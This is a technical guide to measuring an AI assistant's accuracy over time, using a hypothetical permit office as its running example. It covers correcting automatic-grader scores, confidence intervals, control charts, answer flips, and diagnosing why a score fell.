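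Language models can mark such lists item by item. In *ListQA* (2026), a test of questions whose answers are lists, people marked 3,313 items from three models' responses. The automatic grader agreed with them on 92.8% of the items and was slightly stricter. When an answer is written in paragraphs, the grader has to pick out each claim first, so it can also miss a claim or separate it from a condition such as "only for corner lots".

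Accuracy on short questions may also overstate accuracy in long answers. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) asked 16 models the same 3,000 factual questions both one at a time and in 600 long queries that each combined five questions on a topic. A grader compared each fact, in both the short and long responses, with the reference answer for that fact. It agreed with a human marker on 92.0% of the short responses and 94.8% of the long ones.

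Almost all the models did better on the single questions. In the long answers, accuracy fell steadily from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. The model that wrote the questions may have tended to start with the best-known fact in each article, which would explain part of this fall. After four correct facts in a row, the next was correct 57% of the time, compared with 24% after three wrong ones. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues describe this as momentum, but a run of correct answers is also a sign of an easy topic, and they deliberately mixed very popular topics with obscure ones.

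The models were small, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, so larger ones may lose less. Still, an assistant that correctly answers "How much is a fence permit?" may get the fee wrong in the fourth sentence of a reply about fences, sheds and driveways. The office's reference set should include longer requests like this, with a separate reference answer for each fact.

### Correcting the raw score

Even a good grader can be too strict or too lenient. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of questions about statutes, the automatic grader passed 62.1% of GPT-4o's answers, while people passed 72.0%. The automatic grader often failed answers that were right but not specific enough. The grader in *BLUEX v2* (2026), a test built from Brazilian university entrance exams, erred mostly by passing answers that people had failed. *BLUEX v2* describes leniency as preferable in a test meant to rank models,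 but for a permit office leniency is more dangerous than strictness because it hides wrong answers.

Overall agreement with people doesn't show whether a grader passes too many answers or too few. If 90% of answers are correct, a grader that passes everything agrees with people 90% of the time. We therefore need both the grader's *sensitivity*, the share of correct answers that it passes, and its *specificity*, the share of incorrect answers that it fails. For the grader in *Beyond Case Law*, sensitivity works out to 85% and specificity to 97%. To estimate these rates, people mark a *calibration sample* of responses that the automatic grader has also marked.

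Let *t* be the true accuracy, *r* the raw score, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity. The grader passes a share *Se* of the correct answers and, by mistake, a share 1 − *Sp* of the incorrect ones, so on average

*r* = *t* × *Se* + (1 − *t*) × (1 − *Sp*).

Collecting the terms in *t* gives *r* = *t*(*Se* + *Sp* − 1) + 1 − *Sp*, and therefore

*t* = (*r* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models used as graders.

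If the permit office's grader has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.85, a raw score of 82% means a true accuracy of (0.82 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.67 / 0.80 = 83.75%. If the specificity is only 0.70, the same raw score means a true accuracy of 0.52 / 0.65 = 80%. In that second case, with 320 correct and 80 incorrect answers, the grader passes 304 of the correct answers and 24 of the incorrect ones, which gives 328 out of 400, or 82%.

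Whether the raw score is too high or too low depends on the assistant's true accuracy as well as on the grader. The grader's two kinds of mistake cancel when the true accuracy is (1 − *Sp*) / (2 − *Se* − *Sp*), which is 75% for the first grader and about 86% for the more lenient one. The raw score is too low for an assistant above that accuracy and too high for one below it.

Grader errors also make changes in accuracy look smaller. If the assistant's true accuracy rises by five points, the raw score rises by only 5 × 0.80 = 4 points with the first grader and 3.25 with the second. A chart of raw scores will still move in the right direction on average if the grader's error rates stay the same, so the office should use a fixed snapshot for the grader as well as for the assistant.

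### How many responses people need to mark

The corrected score is uncertain because the office tests only some of the questions residents could ask, and because it estimates sensitivity and specificity from a sample. If the test has *N* responses, and the calibration sample has *m*<sub>1</sub> truly correct and *m*<sub>0</sub> truly incorrect ones, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

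[*r*(1 − *r*)/*N* + (1 − *t*)²*Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*<sub>0</sub> + *t*²*Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*<sub>1</sub>] / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)².

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 times the square root of this on either side of the estimate. Lee and colleagues add small adjustments that make the interval more reliable for small samples. In their simulations, with 1,000 test responses and 200 calibration responses, the corrected intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw score almost never did, except near the few accuracies where the grader's mistakes cancelled out.

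They report that about 200 calibration responses are enough for an interval less than ten points wide when the sensitivity is 0.9, the specificity is 0.7, the raw score is 30% and the number of test responses is unlimited. This example is unusually favorable because a raw score of 30% at those rates implies a true accuracy of zero, so the interval can extend only upward.

The permit office has 400 test responses. If it also has people mark 200 other randomly chosen responses, about 167 will be correct and 33 incorrect, and the formula gives an accuracy of 83.75%, plus or minus 6.3 points. With only 33 incorrect responses, the estimate of the grader's specificity is imprecise. If the grader marks 28 of them incorrect, the estimate is 0.85, but the true figure could easily be 0.75 or 0.95. More human marking would reduce the uncertainty, but even if the office knew the grader's sensitivity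 and specificity exactly, 400 test responses would still leave an uncertainty of 4.7 points.

Staff have to sort responses into correct and incorrect by the human mark. Looking for incorrect responses only among those the grader failed would ruin the estimate, because it would miss the wrong answers that the grader passed. Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the work between the two groups gives about 55 incorrect and 145 correct responses for this grader. Here that split narrows the interval by only a tenth of a point, so a plain random sample is good enough.

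The permit office could instead ignore the grader, have people mark 200 random responses, and report the share they pass. The uncertainty would then be 5.1 points, less than with the correction. Lee and colleagues calculate that a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity is worth using only if both exceed about 85%, even with unlimited test responses and a true accuracy of 50%, where the grader helps most. None of the seven graders they tried on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two responses, was good enough, though GPT-4.1-mini qualified on an easier test. Comparing an answer with a reference answer is easier than predicting people's preferences, so the office can expect higher sensitivity and specificity than those graders had on Chatbot Arena.

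The correction is more attractive when the office can use one calibration sample for many weeks. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed since June, the office can use June's values to correct September's raw score, but it can't estimate September's accuracy directly from human marks of June's responses.

The same method works with three marks. The office estimates a three-by-three table instead of two rates, then inverts the table. It shows how often the grader gives each mark to responses that deserve "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". Estimating it requires enough human-marked examples of all three, so an office whose assistant rarely declines to answer may have to merge two of the marks.

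### When one calibration sample does not fit two models

Reusing the sample assumes that the grader's error rates depend only on whether an answer is right. They may also depend on which model wrote it. If a new model writes longer and more confident answers, the grader may miss more of its mistakes. Suppose the specificity falls from 0.85 to 0.75 while the true accuracy stays at 83.75%. The raw score rises by 1.6 points. The correction still uses 0.85 and enlarges the rise to 2.0 points, so the office would report an improvement even though accuracy had not changed.

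*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting a grader's marks can give badly wrong results. Fiedler compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on the biology questions in MMLU-Pro, where Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. He used two graders and corrected their marks twice, first with one calibration sample shared by both models and then with a separate sample for each.

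| Gemma's lead, in points (95% interval) | Grader: Mistral Large | Grader: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw marks | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Corrected, one sample for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Corrected, separate samples | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |

The raw marks already put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction made its apparent lead 2.6 times as large with Mistral Large and 1.9 times as large with Gemma 4 31B. This happened because the correction divides the raw gap by the formula's denominator, *Se* + *Sp* − 1, which statisticians call Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose marks are unrelated to the truth. Mistral Large's *J* was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. Dividing a raw gap of −12.7 points by 0.38 gives −33. Using separate samples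 removed the false confidence, but with a *J* near zero the intervals were too wide to be useful.

These graders were very poor. The grader in *Beyond Case Law* had a *J* of 0.82, and the permit office's has 0.80, so the same mismatch would cause much smaller errors with them. But Fiedler also found a problem in mathematics, where *J* was between 0.40 and 0.67 and did not differ clearly between the two models. The models' true accuracies were 0.3 points apart, but the shared correction put Gemma behind by 8.9 or 5.7 points, with intervals that excluded zero. Comparing error rates can therefore show that a shared sample is unsafe, but finding no clear difference doesn't rule out a problem, especially when the models' accuracies are close.

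Differences of this kind are probably common. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini predict which of two models' responses people would prefer. GPT-4o-mini's estimated specificity was 0.74 for one pair of models, 0.50 for another and 0.44 for a third, though each estimate came from fewer than 50 human labels.

If the office must compare two models, it should mark a calibration sample for each. When style matters, Lee and colleagues also suggest estimating the rates separately for short and long responses, correcting each group, and combining the results.

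### Prediction-powered inference

Chen and colleagues recommend a different correction, *prediction-powered inference*, which does not need the sensitivity and specificity. It takes the grader's raw score on the test responses and adds the average difference between the human and automatic marks in the calibration sample. If people pass 168 of the 200 calibration responses and the grader passes 164, the correction adds two percentage points, so a raw score of 82% becomes 84%.

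A refinement called PPI++ decides how much to rely on the grader:

*t* = *h* + *λ*(*r* − *g*),

where *h* is the share of the calibration sample that people passed, *g* is the share of it that the grader passed, and *λ* is a weight chosen to make the variance as small as possible. With *λ* = 0 the estimate uses only the human marks, and with *λ* = 1 it is ordinary prediction-powered inference. A poor grader gets a weight near zero. PPI++ therefore avoids the division by a small *J* that ruined the biology comparison.

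Chen and colleagues prove that, for large samples, ordinary prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction unless the grader is perfect, and that PPI++ does at least as well as either. Their formulas give these results for the permit office, with 400 test responses and 200 others that people have marked:

| Method | Uncertainty (95%) |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±6.3 points |
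| Prediction-powered inference | ±5.2 points |
| Human marks alone | ±5.1 points |
| PPI++ | ±4.0 points |

These methods gain less from a weaker grader. Chen and colleagues tried them on people's preferences between pairs of models, and the 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen. Each estimate used 41 to 49 human labels. By the standard formula, a simple average of that many labels has an interval about 23 to 26 points wide, so the automatic grader added nothing useful.

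Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the grader is no more accurate than the model it marks, no correction can cut the number of human labels by more than half. They found even smaller savings in practice. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses today's best model to mark equally good models without an answer key. A grader that has the reference answer can be much more accurate than the assistant, so the limit need not apply to the permit office.

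In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ with separate samples put the right model ahead, by 14.9 points with one grader and 13.7 with the other. These estimates are much better than −33, but still about three times the true lead of 4.8, which fell just inside or just outside each interval.

PPI++ has a weakness when an office reuses an old calibration sample, because the average difference between human and automatic marks depends on the assistant's accuracy, even if the grader's sensitivity and specificity never change. With the permit office's grader, human marks average 1.75 points higher than automatic marks when the true accuracy is 83.75%. If a fault then cuts the true accuracy to 60%, the raw score falls to 63%. Ordinary prediction-powered inference with the old sample still adds 1.75 points and gives 64.75%, while the older Rogan–Gladen correction gives exactly 60%. Lee and colleagues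 prefer Rogan–Gladen for this reason.

The best way to correct the score depends on what has changed since people last marked a sample. In a week when the assistant and grader are the same, the office can use the grader's existing sensitivity and specificity. When the office changes the assistant's model, it should have people mark about 200 of the new model's responses and use PPI++. In both cases it should publish the raw score, the corrected score and the size of the calibration sample, so that readers can redo the correction if the grader's error rates turn out to be wrong.

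## Telling a real change from chance

Suppose the permit office's assistant answers 336 of its 400 questions correctly one week and 320 the next, so its score falls from 84% to 80%. Its answers vary from run to run, so the score would probably have moved a little even if nothing had changed. The office needs to know whether chance alone could plausibly produce a four-point fall. (Mistakes by the grader would add to the uncertainty.)

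### Comparing two runs question by question

The *standard error* of a score is the typical size of its chance error. For a score *p* on *n* questions marked right or wrong, it is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

This gives 1.8 points for the 84% and 2.0 points for the 80%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool, so the formula covers chance in both the office's choice of questions and the answers. If the two runs are separate samples, the standard error of the difference is √(1.8² + 2.0²) = 2.7 points. The 95% interval for the fall is 4 points plus or minus 5.3, so chance could easily explain it.

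But the office asked the same 400 questions both times, and a question that was hard in the first week was probably hard in the second. A paired comparison removes the effect of this shared difficulty. Each question gets a difference *d* of −1 if its answer went from right to wrong, +1 if it went from wrong to right, and 0 if its mark stayed the same. The standard error of the change is √(Var(*d*)/*n*).

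If 26 answers turned wrong and 10 turned right, the average of *d* is −16/400, or −4 points, and the variance of *d* is 36/400 − 0.04² = 0.088. The standard error is 1.5 points, so the fall is 4 points plus or minus 2.9, which is unlikely to be chance. A quicker check uses only the 36 changed marks. If each were equally likely to go either way, they would split 26 to 10 or more unevenly about 1% of the time.

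Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired standard error is usually about the same as the standard error of one score. For the permit office that would be 1.8 points, which is a reasonable figure to plan with until it has two runs to compare. Two versions of one assistant should usually agree more than two unrelated models do, so the office's paired standard error may be smaller.

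### Asking each question more than once

To measure how much the answers vary by chance, the office can run the unchanged assistant twice on the same day. If the marks differ on 24 of the 400 questions, then about 24 changed marks are normal, with about 12 in each direction. Only an uneven split or a much larger number suggests a real change.

How much this matters depends on what the office wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on all similar questions. If staff ask whether the assistant has changed on these 400 questions, they need to allow only for variation in its answers, and the interval shrinks to about 4 plus or minus 2.4. To make a claim about residents' questions in general, they need the wider interval of plus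 or minus 2.9. NIST found pairs of models that clearly differed on a fixed set, but the evidence was too weak to show that they differed on similar questions in general.

Averaging several answers to each question reduces the luck of the answers but not the luck of the draw. In Miller's formula, the variance of a score is

(Var(*x*) + E[*σ*²]/*K*) / *n*,

where *x* is the model's chance of getting a question right, *σ*² is the variance of its marks on that question, and *K* is the number of answers per question. If the values of *x* are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

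The same arithmetic applies to differences between two runs. In the permit office's case, the variance of *d* is about 0.09, of which 0.06 comes from varying answers (24/400). Collecting four answers per question each week would reduce the variance to 0.03 + 0.06/4 = 0.045, which lowers the standard error as much as doubling the number of questions would. Staff need to average the four marks for each question before calculating the standard error, because treating 1,600 answers as 1,600 separate questions would make the interval too narrow.

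Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier answers. In one of his examples, a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly ranges evenly from one third to certainty across questions, so its average accuracy is 67%. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its likelier answer and its accuracy rises to 75%, so the repeatable score doesn't describe the system that people use.

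### Related questions and small sets

All these formulas assume that questions are independent, but questions that depend on the same official page are not. Statisticians treat such a group as a *cluster* and add up the deviations from the average within each cluster before squaring them, so errors that occur together count for more. Miller found that this tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, but raised it by only 10% on another reading test.

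Adjusting for questions that share a source could reverse the permit office's conclusion. Suppose the 400 questions form 200 pairs, each about one page, and both marks in a pair always change together, with 13 pairs turning wrong and 5 turning right. The fall is still four points, but the margin of error is now plus or minus 4.1 points, so the interval includes zero. Since staff already record the source of each reference answer, a program can group the questions by source and make this adjustment.

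The usual formula also fails on small sets. If the assistant answers all 20 questions about demolition correctly, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if its accuracy were certainly 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of various sizes and found that the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the formula for large samples.) They recommend the Wilson interval, which standard statistical software can calculate, or a Bayesian interval that starts by assuming every accuracy is equally likely. For 20 correct answers out of 20, both give a lower limit of 84%.

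With 336 correct out of 400, the Wilson interval runs from 80.1% to 87.3% and the usual interval from 80.4% to 87.6%. The choice hardly matters for the office's overall score, but it does matter for separate scores on demolition, fences or street stalls, which are based on fewer answers. Bowyer and colleagues found that the bootstrap, a popular alternative that resamples the data, did not solve the problem of small samples.

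### How small a change a set can detect

An interval that just excludes zero is a poor basis for planning, because a true change of that size would go unnoticed about half the time. Miller gives a formula for the smallest change that a test will detect with a chosen probability. For 80% probability, and a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, it is

2.8 × √(variance of the difference per question / *n*).

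These are the results for an assistant near 84%, using the permit office's variances:

| Questions | Separate samples | Same questions, one answer each | Same questions, four answers each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.5 points | 8.4 points | 5.9 points |
| 200 | 10.3 | 5.9 | 4.2 |
| 400 | 7.3 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 2,000 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

Detecting a change half as large takes four times as many questions. An office would need several thousand questions to detect a one-point change in how well it serves residents, and it may be wiser to accept that it can't detect a change that small. Miller suggests at least 1,000 questions for new public tests, based on an example in which detecting a three-point difference takes 969.

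### The cost of looking every week

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing has changed. In 52 independent weekly tests, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95<sup>52</sup>, or 93%. Comparing every week with the same baseline makes the tests dependent, which changes this figure. If the baseline score is high by chance, every later week can look worse than it.

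Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured the problem on streams of scores from an automatic grader, using a program that checked for a change after every new score. A conventional test at the 5% level, applied to the most recent scores, raised a false alarm on 75% of the unchanged streams in one dataset and 67% in another. In streams that did change, several of the test's apparent detections were alarms raised before the change.

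Factories have used *control charts* for a century to tell real changes from chance. A Shewhart chart, the simplest kind, raises an alarm when a single result falls outside fixed limits, usually three standard errors from the expected value. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) explains that this chart detects large shifts but doesn't use earlier results. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small shortfalls from week to week, so it detects a modest fall that lasts. An EWMA chart tracks an average that gives recent weeks more weight.

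Users judge a chart by its *average run length*, which JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts* defines as the expected number of observations before an alarm. It should be long when nothing has changed and short after a real fall in accuracy. Even when nothing has changed, the average is finite at every setting, so an office that runs a chart for long enough will eventually get a false alarm.

*Anytime-valid* tests limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, and they work like a series of fair bets. Suppose the assistant has always answered a certain question correctly 90% of the time. A gambler starts with $1 and bets that its accuracy has fallen. Each wrong answer multiplies the money by 1.45 and each right one by 0.95. If accuracy is still 90%, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 1.45 = 1, so the gambler expects to gain nothing. If accuracy has dropped to 60%, the average is 1.15 and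 the money tends to grow. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that in a fair game the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 1 in 20. Staff can therefore check the total after every answer and raise an alarm at $20, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm over the life of the test.

Li's version of the betting test allowed a 10% risk of a false alarm, and raised one on about 3% of unchanged streams. It detected a subtle change of grader model in 97% of streams from one dataset and 83% from the other, compared with 8% and 40% for a method related to the CUSUM chart. This comparison somewhat overstates the betting test's advantage, because a chart tuned to the expected size of the change would have done better. The 10% limit is also guaranteed only if the original accuracy is known. Li could calculate that accuracy exactly for a fixed list of items, but an office has to estimate it.

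### An alarm rule for the permit office

A CUSUM chart suits the permit office because staff can keep it in a spreadsheet, and a false alarm leads to only a few extra runs. They start by running the 400 questions ten times with the current snapshot. Suppose the average is 336 correct. The same-day comparison gives a standard error of √(400 × 0.03) = 3.5 answers for one run on these fixed questions.

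Next, staff choose the smallest lasting fall worth catching, say two points, or 8 answers. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends an allowance of half that fall, here 4 answers, because this catches a fall of that size soonest for a given rate of false alarms. Each week staff take the shortfall from 336, subtract the allowance, and add the result to a running total that never goes below zero. The alarm sounds when the total reaches 10.

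| Week | Correct answers | Shortfall from 336 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 338 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 331 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 329 | 7 | 4 |
| 4 | 327 | 9 | 9 |
| 5 | 330 | 6 | 11 (alarm) |

A Shewhart chart would not have raised an alarm, because its limit of three standard errors is at 325 answers. A sudden fall to 320 would trigger the CUSUM alarm at once, since 16 − 4 is 12. By a standard approximation, the CUSUM chart takes about three weeks on average to detect a lasting two-point fall and about 16 weeks to detect a one-point fall. Common software defaults, such as those SigmaXL lists, use an allowance of half a standard error. Here that would tune the CUSUM chart to a fall of less than one point, which is probably too small to be worth investigating.

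The ten baseline runs are worth the expense because they make false alarms rarer. With an exact baseline, the same approximation gives less than one false alarm every 4,000 weeks. If the average of the ten runs is too high by its own standard error, 1.1 answers, there is a false alarm about every 630 weeks. If staff used a single run as the baseline and it was 3.5 answers too high, they would get one about every six months. Weekly scores may vary more than same-day runs do, so staff should check the standard error again after a few months with no sign of a change.

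After an alarm, staff should run the question set four more times and compare only these new runs with the baseline. The runs that set off the alarm are a biased sample because their low scores triggered it. Comparing four new runs with the ten baseline runs measures the change on these questions to within about one point. If the new runs also show a fall, staff can start looking for its cause. A planned change of model needs a new baseline.

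### Stable scores can hide changed answers

If 26 answers turn wrong and 26 others turn right, the score stays at 84% and a chart of it shows no change. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) calls a change from right to wrong a *negative flip*, and defines the negative flip rate as the share of previously correct answers that are now wrong. In the permit office's example, the rate is 26/336, or 7.7%, compared with about 3.6% when nothing has changed.

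Even strong models often flip many answers. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) reversed the order of the options in 1,700 multiple-choice questions. GPT-6.1 Sol then answered six more questions correctly overall, with 62 answers changing from wrong to right and 56 from right to wrong. On another 52 questions, it changed from one wrong answer to a different wrong one.

In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) tried to separate such flips from noise by asking four small models 2,000 questions ten times each. Between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, overall accuracy rose by 2.8 points, while the number of correct answers changed by more than his noise threshold on 28% of the questions. The figure for Llama 3 and 3.1 was at least 21%, though the paper's counts for that pair are inconsistent. He used one threshold for all the questions in a pair, which is too low for questions that a model gets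 right about half the time, because their scores can easily move by two out of ten by chance. The Qwen result is more convincing because the scores on half of the changed questions moved by at least nine out of ten.

Cacioli also compared the two Llama models using a single answer to each question at a temperature of zero. This flagged 329 questions as changed. By his measure, 83 of those had not changed, and the comparison missed 179 that had. These numbers depend on his threshold, but one run per week is a poor guide to which answers have changed. When an answer changes, staff should ask the question several more times before treating the change as a fault.

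Even irrelevant text can cause flips. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of meaningless words before each question. On SimpleQA Verified, Mistral Large 3's accuracy fell by only 1.8 points on average, but by 52 points on the worst-affected tenth of questions. For GPT-5.5, the falls were 0.9 and 11 points. Picking out the worst tenth always produces an apparent fall, even from chance alone, so the researchers estimated how large that fall would be with no added text and subtracted it. An office that reports its own worst-affected questions needs to make the same correction.

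Sheng and Lu tested several signals for predicting which questions a new model will get wrong, so that those questions could go to the old model instead. The signals included the new model's confidence, and no single one worked best across tasks and updates. When they sent the riskiest 10% of questions to the old model, accuracy clearly rose in only one of the three cases they highlight, by 1.8 points. Going back to the old model entirely also causes flips. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), moving from Llama 3 to 3.1 lost 6.7% of the old model's correct judgements about whether documents were relevant, but moving back would have lost 21.8% of the new model's.

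### A separate limit for high-stakes questions

Suppose 40 of the permit office's 400 questions concern safety, such as whether a resident may dig near a gas pipe before an inspection. If six of these answers become wrong and six answers about opening hours become right, the number of correct answers stays the same, but the service is much more dangerous. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) proposes a maximum probability for each kind of severe error, so that improvements elsewhere cannot make up for exceeding it. The paper supports this with an argument rather than an experiment, but the argument is sound, because better answers about opening hours do not help a resident who hits a gas pipe.

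A strict limit on the error rate is hard to verify with a small set of questions. Even if the assistant answers all 40 safety questions correctly, its true error rate on similar questions could be as high as 7%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the office would need 299 independent questions and no errors. Asking the same 40 questions eight times would produce 320 answers but little evidence about safety questions that are not on the list.

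The office should therefore add safety questions faster than other kinds, and use a rule that doesn't depend on the average. Under this rule, staff read every wrong safety answer on the day it appears and ask the question five more times. If at least two of the five new answers are wrong, staff stop the assistant from answering on that subject and refer residents to the permit desk until they find the fault. If the assistant still answers the question correctly 99% of the time, the five repeats would trigger this step only about once in a thousand tries. If its accuracy has fallen to 50%, they would trigger it about four times in five.

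## Finding out why the score moved

Repeated runs can confirm that the permit office's score has fallen, but not that the assistant has got worse. A stricter grader or an outdated reference answer can also lower the score. At least seven things can change between two scores, and each needs a different test.

| What may have changed | Test | Sign that it is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Run the old and new snapshots on the same day | Only the new one scores lower |
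| The software that serves the model | Run the same snapshot through another hosting company | The two hosts' scores differ |
| The prompt, including worked examples | Restore last month's prompt | The score recovers |
| The retrieved documents | Restore last month's index | The score recovers |
| The world | Recheck the reference answers against their sources | The lost marks are on facts that have changed |
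| The grader | Have today's grader mark last month's stored answers | The marks differ from last month's |
| The human raters | Mix stored answers into their work, unlabelled | They rate the same answers lower than before |

The office can run these tests only if it has kept last month's responses, prompt and *index*, the searchable collection of passages. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) also recommends recording the model's name and the time of every run. It points out that the effects of new weights, new safety rules, new serving software and ordinary randomness can all look alike from outside. In the paper's own small trial, a database function that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests that an unannounced change in the provider's infrastructure was the cause, but the trial ran each prompt only three to five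 times, so chance is at least as good an explanation.

Staff can also run an unchanged *control model* alongside the assistant. This could be a model with downloadable weights that the office runs on its own computer without updating the weights or software. It receives the same questions and retrieved passages as the assistant, and the same grader marks its answers. If the assistant's score falls by four points and the control's by three, most of the drop comes from the questions, passages or grader they share, and about one point comes from changes to the provider's model or software. This is only a rough estimate, because two models can react differently to the same missing passage.

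### A four-point fall with no change in the model

Suppose the assistant's average score fell from 84% last month to 80% this month, with the same snapshot and prompt. Staff begin with the tests that don't require new answers.

First, they have today's grader mark last month's stored answers. It gives them 83% instead of 84%. The answers are identical, so the grader has become stricter by about a point, perhaps because the office requested the grader model by a name that now refers to a newer one. The fair comparison is between 83% and 80%.

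Next, staff recheck the reference answers. Four facts have changed since last month, and the grader has been marking the assistant's new answers wrong. Re-marking this month's responses raises the score from 80% to 81%. Last month's marks stay the same because the old answers were correct then.

Finally, they restore last month's index, with the pages about those four facts brought up to date. The score rises to 83%.

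| | Last month | This month | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first reported | 84% | 80% | 4 points |
| With the same grader | 83% | 80% | 3 |
| With up-to-date reference answers | 83% | 81% | 2 |
| With the old index | 83% | 83% | 0 |

Residents were therefore getting worse answers, but accuracy had fallen by two points rather than four. Staff can now list the questions whose answers recovered and compare the passages each index supplied. They might find that the new index cuts pages into shorter passages and separates fees from their headings.

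The first two tests reuse stored answers, so chance variation in the assistant's answers can't affect them. The third needs new answers. The office's baseline gave a standard error of 3.5 answers per run, so the difference between one run on each index is uncertain by 2.4 points either way, which is more than the effect. Four runs on each index reduce the uncertainty to 1.2 points.

The order also matters. If staff had restored the old index before they updated anything, the assistant would have found the old fees and matched the outdated reference answers, so the score would have risen even though the answers were out of date. Causes can also overlap. If a question fails both because its passage is missing and because the grader has become too strict about wording, fixing only one of these problems won't change the result, so staff should restore everything for the final run.

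### Questions whose answers should stay the same

Rechecking reference answers is harder when the facts change daily. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost every day from July to November 2024. It separated questions that events could affect, such as who would win a given state, from questions with stable answers, such as how the election process works. It added 32 questions from general tests of mathematics, medicine and factual knowledge. Eight of the models had no internet access, so news could not reach them. If one of those models starts giving different answers to stable questions and keeps giving them, the model or its software has probably changed.

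The researchers measured how far each response's meaning was from the model's average response to the same question. This method detects a change but doesn't show whether the answers became more or less accurate. GPT-4o's responses shifted abruptly on 2 October, when OpenAI switched the GPT-4o name from the model's May snapshot to its August snapshot.

Another shift appeared in several Claude and GPT models at once on 3 September, and Cen and colleagues could not match it to any known update. Two of the Claude models were dated snapshots, which are meant to stay fixed, and two competing companies are unlikely to change their models on the same day. The more likely cause is something the models shared, such as the researchers' own software for sending questions. If the scores of a permit office's assistant and control model jump at the same time, the office should check its own testing setup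 first.

### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known study of a model changing over time. It compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. One test prompted the models to think step by step about whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. The study appeared after months of complaints that GPT-4 had gotten worse, and many people took it as proof that the complaints were right.

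Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, noticed that all 500 numbers were prime. They tested the same models on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes above 30, so that the models could not take an easy shortcut. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered that a number was prime, and the June version nearly always answered that it wasn't. Even when the March version wrote out its reasoning, it listed the possible divisors and then stated, without testing them, that none divided the number.

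A model that always answers "prime" scores 100% on a test made up of primes, and one that always answers "not prime" scores 0%. On a test with equal numbers of primes and non-primes, both score 50%. The study therefore measured a change in the answer GPT-4 usually gave. It gives no evidence that GPT-4 lost an ability, since neither version could do the task.

The code test has a similar weakness. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10% on 50 easy problems, but the June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that nobody had checked whether the code inside the marks was correct.

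They also accepted that a change in a model's behavior can do as much damage as a loss of ability. Software that passed GPT-4's output straight to another program would have broken in June. The permit office's test could have the same flaw as the prime-number test if the right answer to every "Do I need a permit?" question were yes. The office should include plenty of questions where the answer is no, and report accuracy separately for the two groups.

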